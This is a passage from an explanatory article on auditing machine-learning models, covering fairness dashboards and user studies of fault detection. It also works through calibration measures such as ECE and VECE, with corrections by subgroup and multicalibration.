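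Another tab splits the cases by one or two features and compares error rates. Users can state how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and the tool finds the best threshold. It can also set a separate threshold for each group to meet a chosen definition of fairness. In the demonstration, labelling equal shares of men and women as high earners meant raising the threshold for men and lowering it for women. The tool picks thresholds using the same cases it uses to report performance (only 500 in the demonstration), so the results will tend to look a little too good.

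### Three case studies

The paper describes three uses of the tool. In one, a researcher at a large technology company examined a model already in use and saw that the curve for an important feature was flat for every case they tried. These were ICE curves, which each show a single case, so the flatness could not come from averaging opposite effects. A bug was keeping the feature from reaching the model.

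In another case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement and noticed that one nearly always gave higher predictions. Its code had swapped patients' first and last measurements. The same code had prepared both the training and test data, so the error rates had looked reasonable despite the mistake.

In the third, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk. For many encounters, the most similar case with the opposite prediction differed only in the date, time and officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than the person's age, gender or race.

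The tool's similarity measure makes that conclusion less secure. When two cases differ on a categorical feature, the tool adds to the distance between them the probability that two random cases would share the same value. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 1/500 = 0.002, while a different gender would add at least 0.5. The search therefore tends to return cases with a different officer. These cases show that the officer affects the model's predictions, but not that the officer matters more than race or gender.

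The students also compared error rates by race. Their labels recorded what officers did, so equal error rates would show that the model predicted the officers' actions equally well for each group, not that the officers had treated the groups equally.

Google's team improved the tool over 15 months using user feedback. For example, the display confused users by rearranging itself after every change of threshold, so the team replaced it with a simpler display. But the paper does not report a test in which users looked for known faults, and three successes are not enough to estimate how often people miss a problem or see one that isn't there.

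### Are the older tools still maintained?

The What-If Tool has not had regular releases for years. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects, lists version 1.8.1 from October 2021 as the latest. Ecosyste.ms, a similar site, recorded a code update in September 2024 and showed in May 2025 that Google had not archived the project. SourcePulse's automatically generated page, *what-if-tool by PAIR-code*, lists a more recent change, so some work may be continuing.

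Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and became a community project, provides code for measuring and reducing unfairness, as does IBM's AI Fairness 360. Fairlearn once had a dashboard too, but its developers had stopped working on it by the time *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) described the project.

Fairness dashboards are also rare in software that builds models automatically. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, examined eight such tools for use in hiring and found that very few had dashboards showing measures like the gap in selection rates between groups. Users of the others would often have to write code or find another program.

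### Watching gaps during training

Most dashboards examine a finished model. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) describes one that tracks subgroup performance during training, alongside the usual graphs of the model's progress.

One test used a program that detects objects in photos taken from cars. Its overall score, which measures how well it finds objects without false alarms, was 85.2%. The score was 94.8% for men in daylight and 59.3% for women at night, a gap that became visible after about 20 passes through the training data. Adding a penalty for unequal performance and more varied training images cut the gap from 35 to 18 percentage points, while the overall score fell to 83.1%.

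Developers who see a gap early could stop work on a bad model before finishing it. But comparing men in daylight with women at night does not show how much gender matters, because the groups also differ in lighting. Separating the two effects would require scores for men at night and women in daylight as well. The version of the model with the smallest gap may also have done well only by chance, so it needs a final test on fresh data.

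### Sorting the errors

In *RISE* (2026), Chen and Grant present a different kind of plot that, like FairTree, uses residuals. If a model gives someone an 80% chance of a high income, the residual is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if they have a high income and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 if they don't. RISE sorts the residuals from lowest to highest and draws a curve for each group.

For an accurate model, most of the curve is close to zero, with large errors only at the ends. RISE marks the two bends, or "knees", where the errors start to grow. If one group's curve bends sooner, large errors affect a bigger share of that group. FairTree instead sorts the cases by a feature such as age, so it can show where along that feature the errors change. RISE can show this only if the user first divides the cases by age.

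Chen and Grant compared models from three training methods on driving data. Lower numbers in the last two columns mean that the groups' curves are more alike:

| Training method | Accuracy | Difference in position of knees | Difference in size of errors at knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 98.3% | 0.395 | 1.449 |
| IRM | 48.9% | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| MBDG | 96.0% | 0.042 | 0.040 |

The IRM model treats the groups alike but is wrong more than half the time, so similar curves are not enough. The other two results are harder to interpret. Chen and Grant describe IGA's curves as closest to the ideal and say that MBDG's reveal significant disparities, but by their own measures the differences are much larger for IGA. This may be because the last column divides by the size of the overall error at each knee, which can be tiny in an accurate model. They did not report a user study, so it is unclear what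 other people would conclude from the plots.

### Looking for planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice faults. They altered the Adult data, trained models on it and asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine the models. Six participants had an additive model with one curve per feature. These curves have the same shape as PD plots drawn on the scale where the effects add up. The other five had boosted trees and plots made with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features.

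There were six problems to find:

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners, as if filling in missing values | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data, but proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
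| Only 20 mistakes available for working out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but on average they noticed fewer than half of the problems. The two problems that most participants noticed can be recognised without reading a plot. Participants made only 11 of a possible 44 detections (25%) of the four faults in the data.

The altered ages caused a sharp spike in the predictions at 38. One participant said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and decided that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

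Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on the single-feature plots, and nearly half misunderstood it completely.

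People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. The additive model's plots were easier to understand than the SHAP plots. But everyone had some kind of plot, so the study cannot show whether plots helped or hurt.

Simpler curves may be easier to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) studied 57 people and found that the number of peaks and dips in a curve helps predict how much mental effort it takes to understand. But smoothing the curves to make them easier to read could remove the spike at age 38, which was the evidence of a fault.

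### Convincing explanations that are wrong

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested what people conclude from groups of a model's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students examined a model that detects objects in everyday photos. Cabrera had earlier led the work on FairVis, which had no user study.

Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photos and described the kind of photo the model seemed to get wrong, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two algorithms that group similar photos with many errors. Others were random selections of the model's mistakes. The researchers then collected up to 40 photos matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

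They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random mistakes. Some checks used as few as 15 photos, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Some individual verdicts are therefore probably wrong.

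A description that fitted most of the photos in a set was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. The algorithms select mistakes by design, so they might, for example, show many failures on snowy roads even if the model handles most other snowy roads well.

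People also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Three students saw each set. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the sets produced by the two algorithms, and all different for 30%.

### Using fairness toolkits under time pressure

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. The practitioners, who had all encountered fairness problems at work, were asked to predict which Portuguese school pupils needed extra tutoring and to check whether the model was fair.

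Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of these seven considered that other features could reveal the same information. But Hurlin and colleagues' lending model failed a fairness test even though gender was not an input.

The toolkits also influenced how people defined the problem. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the task.

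Several people liked Fairlearn's old dashboard and thought it would help them spot problems quickly and explain them to managers. But Deng and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard led to better decisions. In their separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about time pressure said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. This haste makes misleading defaults and examples more dangerous.

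### Choosing a chatbot with a custom ranking

There is often no single right answer, because people want different things from a model. Jung and colleagues built an interface that uses votes from LMArena to let users rank chatbots according to their own needs. They sorted the prompts into 400 detailed topics within broader categories. Users choose the topics that matter to them, weight some more heavily than others, and see how the ranking changes.

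A model's overall rank can differ greatly from its rank on one kind of task. Votes from April to July 2025 covered eight of Anthropic's Claude models. None ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for processing and analysing data.

Ten people with experience of AI used the interface to choose a model for a particular purpose, such as tutoring. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another had read that Gemini was strong in general and that Grok was good at creative writing, and found support for both opinions. A third saw a model with a 100% win rate but sensibly ignored the result because it was based on so few votes.

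The study shows that interaction can change people's minds and help them notice weak evidence. It does not show that they chose better models, because it had no independent measure of which model was best for each purpose. Users can also keep adjusting the weights until their favourite model ranks first. Jung and colleagues warn that a custom ranking may reflect narrow goals or an organisation's biases.

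Choosing different weights cannot correct bad votes either. When only one of two chatbots answered a maths question correctly, voters preferred the correct answer 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. A teacher who gives maths more weight may therefore be rewarding presentation as well as correctness.

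### How to test a dashboard

Chen and Grant outline a suitable study for InsightBoard, in which people would try to find the worst-performing group, choose the best model and identify the cause of a problem. Chen and Grant would measure whether people answered correctly and how long they took, but have left a full user study for later. Larger tests are rare, but Verheyden and colleagues tested a fairness dashboard with 70 people.

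A convincing test would use models with planted faults and compare people who have the dashboard with people who have only the data and a standard table of results. It should also include models without those faults. Otherwise, a dashboard that led people to report faults in every model would get a perfect score.

Until such tests are common, users can check their own conclusions. In Johnson and colleagues' study, several participants asked to see more photos, and one wanted to use them to test a description. The researchers suggest that tools search for examples that contradict a user's theory, because many now retrieve examples similar to those that inspired it. For instance, someone who thinks a model fails on married women under 30 should check all such women in new data, including those the model gets right.

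## How can a model's confidence be checked against a feature?

Suppose a hospital accepts a model's diagnosis when its confidence is above 80% and sends every other case to a doctor. This rule is safe only if 80% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy for a 30-year-old patient as for a 70-year-old. Checking this requires comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy at each age, which neither PD plots nor dashboards such as FairVis do.

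### Same counts, different confidence

PD plots don't use the true outcomes, so a PD plot of the model's confidence would show how sure the model is at each age but not how often it is right.

FairVis does use the true outcomes, but Cabrera and colleagues derive all ten of its measures from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. With a threshold of 50%, a probability of 51% and one of 99% add the same amount to these counts. Two groups can therefore look identical on the dashboard when the model's confidence in them is very different:

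| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 20 |
| False positives | 10 | 10 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
| True negatives | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 90% |

The model is underconfident by 10 percentage points in group C and overconfident by 10 points in group D. If every prediction had its group's average confidence, the hospital's rule would send everyone in group C to a doctor and no one in group D, even though the model is wrong equally often about both groups.

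*Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of count-based measures and points out that weather forecasters, sports bettors and lenders rely on probabilities more than labels. It compares two image classifiers and shows that the slightly more accurate one has much less reliable confidence.

Counts at many thresholds would show whether the model's probabilities match the outcomes. Suppose 300 people in a group have probabilities above 70%, and 240 of them are truly positive. Above 80%, there are 180 people, of whom 160 are truly positive. By subtraction, 120 people have probabilities between 70% and 80%, and 80 of them (67%) are truly positive, slightly fewer than the model predicted. But it is easier to save the model's probabilities and compare them with the outcomes directly.

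### Bands around a PD curve

Some PD plots have a shaded band around the curve. The band that Molnar and colleagues recommend shows how uncertain the curve is, not how confident the model is.

In *Learn-by-Calibrating*, Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and Rajan (2019) trained one neural network to predict a number, such as a person's insurance costs, and another to predict how wide an interval around that number should be. They drew the average intervals as a band on a PD plot. At age 20, the band was wide enough to include the expected costs at age 35.

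This band describes the model's own uncertainty, but it does not show whether that uncertainty is right at each age. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested their intervals on whole data sets. Intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time could pass such a test even if they contained it for 99% of younger people and 81% of older people, provided the two groups were the same size.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

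The usual way to check confidence is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Xenopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to 1920, when a meteorologist named Hallenbeck sorted rain forecasts into a table with ten rows. The modern procedure is similar:

1. Run the model on held-out cases and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
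3. Plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence.

If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula as

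ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the sum runs over all the bins. Take a model that gives 1,000 answers:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 300 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 500 | 95% | 87% | 8 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 points.

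Guo and colleagues used these tools to show that a more accurate model is not always better calibrated. They compared a small neural network with a much deeper one on images in 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's roughly matched its accuracy.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and its value depends on the bins. When Xenopoulos and colleagues changed the number of bins from eight to ten for one random forest, the diagram suggested a noticeably different conclusion. Errors inside a bin can also cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and are right 87% of the time, and the other half have 88% confidence and are right 83% of the time. Confidence and accuracy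 both average 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

Better estimation methods can reduce these problems but not remove them. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from a limited sample without making assumptions.

But even an exact ECE would not show whether calibration differs between subgroups, because it groups together everyone whose predictions have the same confidence, regardless of age, sex or any other feature.

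### An ECE of zero that is wrong for everyone

The income model from earlier is right 86% of the time and has 86% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy matches confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet the confidence is 4 points too low for group A, which has 80% of the people, and 16 points too high for group B.

Kelly and Smyth introduced a measure that detects this. At each value v of a feature, they define the variable-based calibration error (VCE) as

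VCE(v) = |accuracy at v − average confidence at v|.

The average of VCE(v) over all the cases is the VECE, where the added E stands for "expected". For the income model,

VECE = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 points.

VECE adds up the absolute values of the gaps. If the gaps kept their signs, they would cancel: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

For a feature with many values, such as age, Kelly and Smyth estimate VECE with the same formula as ECE, but sort the cases into bins by age instead of confidence. Here is an example with three age bands:

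| Age | People | Accuracy | Average confidence | VCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 300 | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| 30–49 | 400 | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 50 and over | 300 | 86% | 84% | 2 points |

The VECE is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points. Overall accuracy and average confidence are both 86%, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. VCE drops the sign, so the direction is worth reporting separately. Here the model is overconfident only about people aged 30 to 49.

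The feature does not have to be an input to the model. It can be extra information about each case, or something calculated from the input, such as the length of a text.

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for insurance modellers, calls a model auto-calibrated if its predictions are right on average among cases with the same prediction, and conditionally calibrated if they are right on average among cases with the same features. Its simplest example is a model that predicts the same cost, 13,001, for every workers' compensation claim. On test data, the average error (prediction minus actual cost) was only −24. Women's claims contributed −934 to that average and men's contributed +910, so the model underestimated the cost of women's claims on average and overestimated men's.

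### How far ECE and VECE can differ

Kelly and Smyth prove that a model with K possible labels can have an ECE of zero and a VECE of

0.5 − 1/(2K).

The proof constructs such a model. Confidence is the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it must be between 1/K and 1. The model gives every answer the confidence halfway between these limits, 0.5 + 1/(2K). It is always right about younger people but right about older people only 1/K of the time, and the two groups are the same size. Overall accuracy is therefore (1 + 1/K)/2, which equals the confidence, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence is too low for younger people and too high for older people, by 0.5 − 1/(2K) in each case.

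With two labels, confidence is 75% for everyone, while accuracy is 100% for younger people and 50% for older people, so the VECE is 25 points. With ten labels, it would be 45 points. Kelly and Smyth's own proof uses the same idea, but it spreads the confidence over a narrow range and then shrinks that range towards a single value.

The formula gives a gap that can occur, but larger gaps are possible. If a model with two labels has 51% confidence in every answer, is always right about 51% of people and is always wrong about the rest, its ECE is zero and its VECE is almost 50 points. A real model is unlikely to fail this badly, but ECE alone could not rule it out.

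VECE can also be zero when ECE is not. For example, a model with two labels might have 50% confidence in half of its answers and 100% in the other half, with the same mix at every age. If it is right 75% of the time at both confidence levels and at every age, its average confidence equals its accuracy at every age, so the VECE is zero. But the ECE is 25 points, because confidence is 25 points too low in the first half of the answers and 25 points too high in the second. VECE can therefore supplement ECE but not replace it.

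The two measures are equal if all the errors go in one direction. Suppose a model is overconfident at every level of confidence and at every age. Then every gap is confidence minus accuracy, and no gaps can cancel. Averaging them gives the same result whether the bins sort people by confidence or by age:

ECE = VECE = overall average confidence − overall accuracy.

The same holds, with the signs reversed, for a model that is underconfident everywhere. This matters in practice because many models are overconfident everywhere before correction. For these models, differences between age groups appear as a gap between ECE and VECE only after the correction.

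### Plotting confidence against age

Kelly and Smyth's main plot has two curves, one for the model's actual error rate at each age and one for its predicted error, which is 100% minus its confidence. They prefer error to accuracy because, when accuracy is high, small differences are easier to discuss in terms of error. The model is overconfident at ages where its actual error is above its predicted error.

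The curves are drawn with LOESS, a smoothing method that fits a simple curve around each age and gives the nearest cases the most weight. The 95% confidence bands show how precisely the data determine the curves, and help readers judge whether a gap between the curves could be due to chance.

They tried this on a neural network that predicts heart disease, using 49,000 patients to train it, 6,000 to correct its confidence and 15,000 to test it. The ECE was only 0.74%, and the reliability diagram was almost a perfect diagonal. But the VECE for age was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five points or more for the youngest patients and overconfident for older ones. At age 45, it was right about 79% of the time with an average confidence of about 76%, so the VCE was 3 points.

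The model was too confident specifically for the older patients. That pattern matters even if an error of this size makes little difference for one patient.

VECE can also suggest which features to plot. Kelly and Smyth ranked features of the Adult data for another neural network, after correcting its overall confidence:

| Feature | VECE | Largest VCE at any value |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 9.95% | 20.13% |
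| Age | 9.59% | 23.44% |
| Weekly working hours | 7.94% | 18.21% |
| Census weight | 5.06% | 12.08% |

Education has the highest average error, but age has the worst error at a single value. The last column is less reliable because it depends on the point where two estimated curves are furthest apart, and there may be few people near that point.

Capital gains and capital losses both had a VECE of 1.50%, the lowest in the data. Almost everyone in Adult has a zero for each of these features, so these scores may reflect little more than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. The model could still be badly miscalibrated for the few people with large gains.

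### Why the usual corrections leave the problem

Developers often correct a model's confidence after training, using labelled cases that the model has not seen. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's raw output z:

new log-odds = a × z + b.

Beta calibration is a more flexible alternative. It takes the model's score s and computes

new odds = e^c × s^a / (1 − s)^b.

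Both methods fit a and b to the data, and beta calibration also fits c. If a and b are 1 and c is 0, beta calibration leaves the score unchanged.

Neither formula includes age, so two people with the same score before the correction have the same score after it, even if one is 25 and the other is 50. In the income example, any such method would have to replace 86% with the same new value for everybody, which can't be right for both group A (90%) and group B (70%).

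The Adult model shows the effect. Its accuracy was 79.1%, but its confidence was close to 100% at every age. It was overconfident everywhere, so ECE and VECE were both 20.67%, just as the theorem predicts. Kelly and Smyth then tried several corrections:

| Correction | ECE | VECE for age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Platt scaling | 4.57% | 10.13% |
| Scaling-binning | 2.27% | 9.25% |
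| Beta calibration | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Separate corrections by age | 1.64% | 2.11% |

Beta calibration reduced the ECE by more than 90%, but left a VECE of 9.59%. The new confidence was lower but still nearly the same at every age, while the true error rate was much higher around age 50 than among younger and older people. The model was therefore overconfident about people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident about the rest, which the ECE alone does not show.

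However, this model was weak. Always answering "no" is about 76% accurate on Adult, and other models described earlier reached about 85%. A better model might have made more use of age and become less sure of its answers about middle-aged people on its own. The experiment shows that a model with a low ECE can still have a large calibration error at some ages, but not how large that error would be in a well-built income model.

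### Correcting confidence by age

The last row of the table shows Kelly and Smyth's own method. They first train a small decision tree to predict income from age alone, using 2,500 people set aside for correcting the model. The tree can divide these people into at most four age ranges, each with at least a tenth of the people. Kelly and Smyth then run beta calibration separately in each range, so a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same original score can get different corrected scores.

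This brought the VECE for age down from 9.59% to 2.11% without increasing the ECE or changing the accuracy. Some of the remaining error is probably noise. With ten bins of equal size, each has about 1,378 of the 13,781 test cases. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated at every age, chance would produce an average gap of up to about

0.8 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,378) ≈ 0.9 points.

The factor of 0.8 converts a standard deviation into the average size of a random error.

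Kelly and Smyth also tried adding age to the beta calibration formula, which avoids dividing people into ranges. On Adult this worked slightly better than the tree, with an ECE of 1.49% and a VECE of 1.87%. On other data it did worse, and they considered it less reliable.

They repeated the comparison with three more models. One predicted whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit. Another, a version of the language model BERT, judged whether Yelp reviews were positive. The third sorted small pictures from a data set called CIFAR-10H into ten categories, and the feature was how long people typically took to label each picture. This table compares the standard correction they chose for each data set with separate corrections by feature. The last column applies the noise calculation from the Adult example to each data set:

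| Data and feature | Standard: ECE | Standard: VECE | By feature: ECE | By feature: VECE | VECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, age | 1.65% | 9.59% | 1.64% | 2.11% | up to 0.9% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 2.38% | 2.83% | 2.10% | 0.52% | up to 0.7% |
| Yelp, review length | 1.73% | 0.37% | 1.70% | 0.23% | up to 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10H, reaction time | 0.80% | 1.12% | 1.18% | 0.86% | up to 0.8% |

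The gains are clear for the two models that use age. For Yelp, standard beta calibration had already reduced the VECE from 1.93% to 0.37%, and the further drop of 0.14 points is too small to mean much. For the pictures, the VECE fell slightly but the ECE rose.

The correction also lowered the picture classifier's accuracy from 97.2% to 96.0%, which means over 40% more mistakes. With ten categories, a correction changes all ten probabilities and can change which one is highest. Each range of reaction times could have as few as 200 pictures for fitting the correction, which may not have been enough. Developers who correct a model's confidence this way should recheck its accuracy afterwards.

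### Newer models

Kelly and Smyth's models are old, and BERT is tiny by current standards, but the same problem appears in newer systems. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket. Its confidence depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence |
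|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3–5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 63.3% |
| Choice of 11 or more options | 270 | 72.2% | 94.7% |
| Score with 3–5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 66.7% |

The ECE for these 1,040 questions was 7.2%. The figures in the table imply a VECE of about 10%, mostly because of the long lists of options.

Khan and Misri tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a number to make it more or less confident. Using the same number for all questions raised the ECE from 7.3% to 17.3%, because short and long lists needed opposite corrections. Using a separate number for each question type lowered the average ECE across types from 14.3% to 7.3%.

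The correction made the confidence more useful for deciding which questions the model should answer. Khan and Misri aimed to keep the error rate on answered questions near 10%. With the original confidence and one cut-off, the model answered 6.9% of the questions and got 13.0% of those wrong. After the correction, it answered 46.3% and got 10.5% of those wrong. Using the original confidence with a separate cut-off for each type worked almost as well, so most of the benefit came from treating the types separately. However, a language model had written and labelled all the questions, and the correction was less effective on sets of questions not used to fit it.

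Question difficulty is another useful feature to check. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots stated how sure they were of their answers. On the easiest of four levels of one test, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, but they were right 92.0% of the time. On the hardest level, their confidence averaged only 34.2%, but they were still overconfident because their accuracy was even lower.

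Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such patterns without choosing a feature first. They trained a program to place inputs close together if a language model made similar errors in confidence on them, and then averaged the errors among neighbours. They tested 12 language models on four data sets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 6 points higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. These were base models, which had not had the further training that turns them into assistants, so the figures may not apply to chatbots.

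### Average probabilities are not confidence

R-bloggers (2024) describes two packages, one for Python and one for R, that plot three curves together against a feature: the average observed outcome, the average prediction and the PD curve. In a demonstration with a million car insurance records, average predictions closely matched the observed frequency of claims for every feature. The PD curve for the car's weight was different, because heavier cars also tend to have more powerful engines. A calibration check should therefore compare observed outcomes with the average prediction for real cases, not with the PD curve.

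For a classifier, this kind of plot compares the average probability of a positive outcome with the share of positive outcomes. That is not the same as comparing confidence with accuracy. Suppose that people aged 40 fall into two equal groups:

| Predicted chance of a high income | Truly high earners | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| **Average: 50%** | **50%** | **90%** | **70%** |

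At age 40, the average prediction matches the share of high earners, so the plot would show no problem even though the model is overconfident by 20 points.

Confidence can also match accuracy when the predicted probabilities are wrong. If the true shares were 80% and 0%, accuracy would be 80% in one group and 100% in the other. It would average 90%, the same as the confidence, so the VCE would be zero. But the average prediction of 50% would be well above the true share of 40%. A lender who needs the right probability of default should check the predicted probabilities, and a hospital that decides when to trust a diagnosis should check confidence, though doing both takes little effort.

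### Choosing bins and curves

VECE depends on the bins just as ECE does. Take a model that has 80% confidence in every answer and is perfectly calibrated at every age. If all ages are in one bin, its VECE will be close to zero. If each person has a separate bin, accuracy in each bin is either 100% or 0%, and the gap is 20 or 80 points. The expected VECE is then

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points,

although nothing is wrong with the model.

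To account for chance, Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same number of cases. Even that model could have an ECE of about 5% with 681 questions and about 20% with 25. An auditor can run the same simulation for VECE and treat a feature as a problem only if its score is clearly above the simulated one.

Wide bins, by contrast, can hide errors that cancel out. If a model is overconfident about people aged 20 to 24 and equally underconfident about those aged 25 to 29, a ten-year bin could show no error. Smoothing can hide these errors too. Kelly and Smyth used smoothing factors of 0.8 to 0.9, which in LOESS usually means that each point on the curve uses 80% to 90% of the cases. Their plots are therefore suited to broad trends and could miss a narrow range of ages where the model fails. Redrawing the curves with less smoothing is a simple way to check for this.

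VCE can also be zero at an age where high confidence is too high and low confidence is too low. A separate reliability diagram for each age range would reveal this. Xenopoulos and colleagues built a tool, also called Calibrate, in which a user selects part of a feature's histogram and immediately sees a reliability diagram for those cases. The tool can also replace the diagram's bins with a smooth curve that a second model learns from the predictions and outcomes.

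All four practitioners interviewed already checked calibration in subgroups, mostly by hand. When they found a problem, many preferred to create new features for the model instead of adjusting its confidence afterwards. New features can improve the predictions themselves, whereas recalibration mainly brings the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

### One feature at a time

Correcting a model's confidence for one feature may do little for another. After Kelly and Smyth corrected the Adult model's confidence by age, the VECE only fell from 9.95% to 8.53% for education and from 7.94% to 6.02% for working hours. In the bank data, the VECE for account balance was still 3.22% after they corrected for age. In their tests, correcting for one feature did not noticeably worsen calibration for others, but they have no proof that it never would.

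Their definitions also work for combinations of features, but they did not test any combinations in their experiments. Checking each feature separately can miss a calibration error entirely. The model described earlier was right about 40% of younger women and older men, and 100% of older women and younger men, with 25 people in each group. If its confidence is 70% in every answer, the ECE is zero, and so is the VECE for both sex and age, because its accuracy is also 70% overall, for each sex and for each age group. But its confidence is 30 points too high for half of the people and 30 points too low for the other half.

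## Can confidence be checked and corrected for many subgroups at once?

Calibration errors that appear only in combinations of features, such as among older women, call for checking and correcting many subgroups at once. Suppose a model gives everyone a 40% chance of a high income, in a population made up of four equal groups. These are the true shares of high earners:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
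|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Men | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At a 50% threshold, the model labels everyone "not a high earner" with 60% confidence. Its accuracy is also 60% for each sex and each age group, but it is only 50% for older women and younger men, and 70% for everyone else.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. A model meets it if its probabilities are calibrated within every subgroup of a chosen collection at once. The subgroups can overlap. For every subgroup S and every predicted probability v,

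|share of positives among members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. The definition lets a model break this rule for a share α of each subgroup, because some predictions are too rare to check.

The standard applies to the predicted probability of a positive outcome, but with two labels and a threshold of 50% it covers confidence too.

The collection might contain every subgroup defined by up to four features, but it cannot contain every possible set of people. One such set is exactly the high earners, and only a perfect model is calibrated for them.

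### The correction loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that makes a model multicalibrated:

1. Choose the subgroups, a tolerance and a set of score ranges, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. For each subgroup and score range with enough cases, compare the average prediction with the share of positive outcomes.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that subgroup and range by the size of the gap.
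4. Repeat until no gap is too large.

This version corrects each large gap as it reaches it, while others look for the largest gap first. In the income example, the checks on women, men and the two age groups find no large gap. For older women, the average prediction is 40% and the true share is 50%, so the loop raises their predictions to 50%.

Women now have two different predictions. Only the younger women are still at 40%, but 30% of them are high earners, so the group "women" fails a check that it passed before. This is why the loop has to recheck subgroups. It lowers the younger women's predictions to 30%, then makes the same two corrections for men.

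To use the result on new people, the developer has to save the corrections and apply them in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original pseudocode left out this step.

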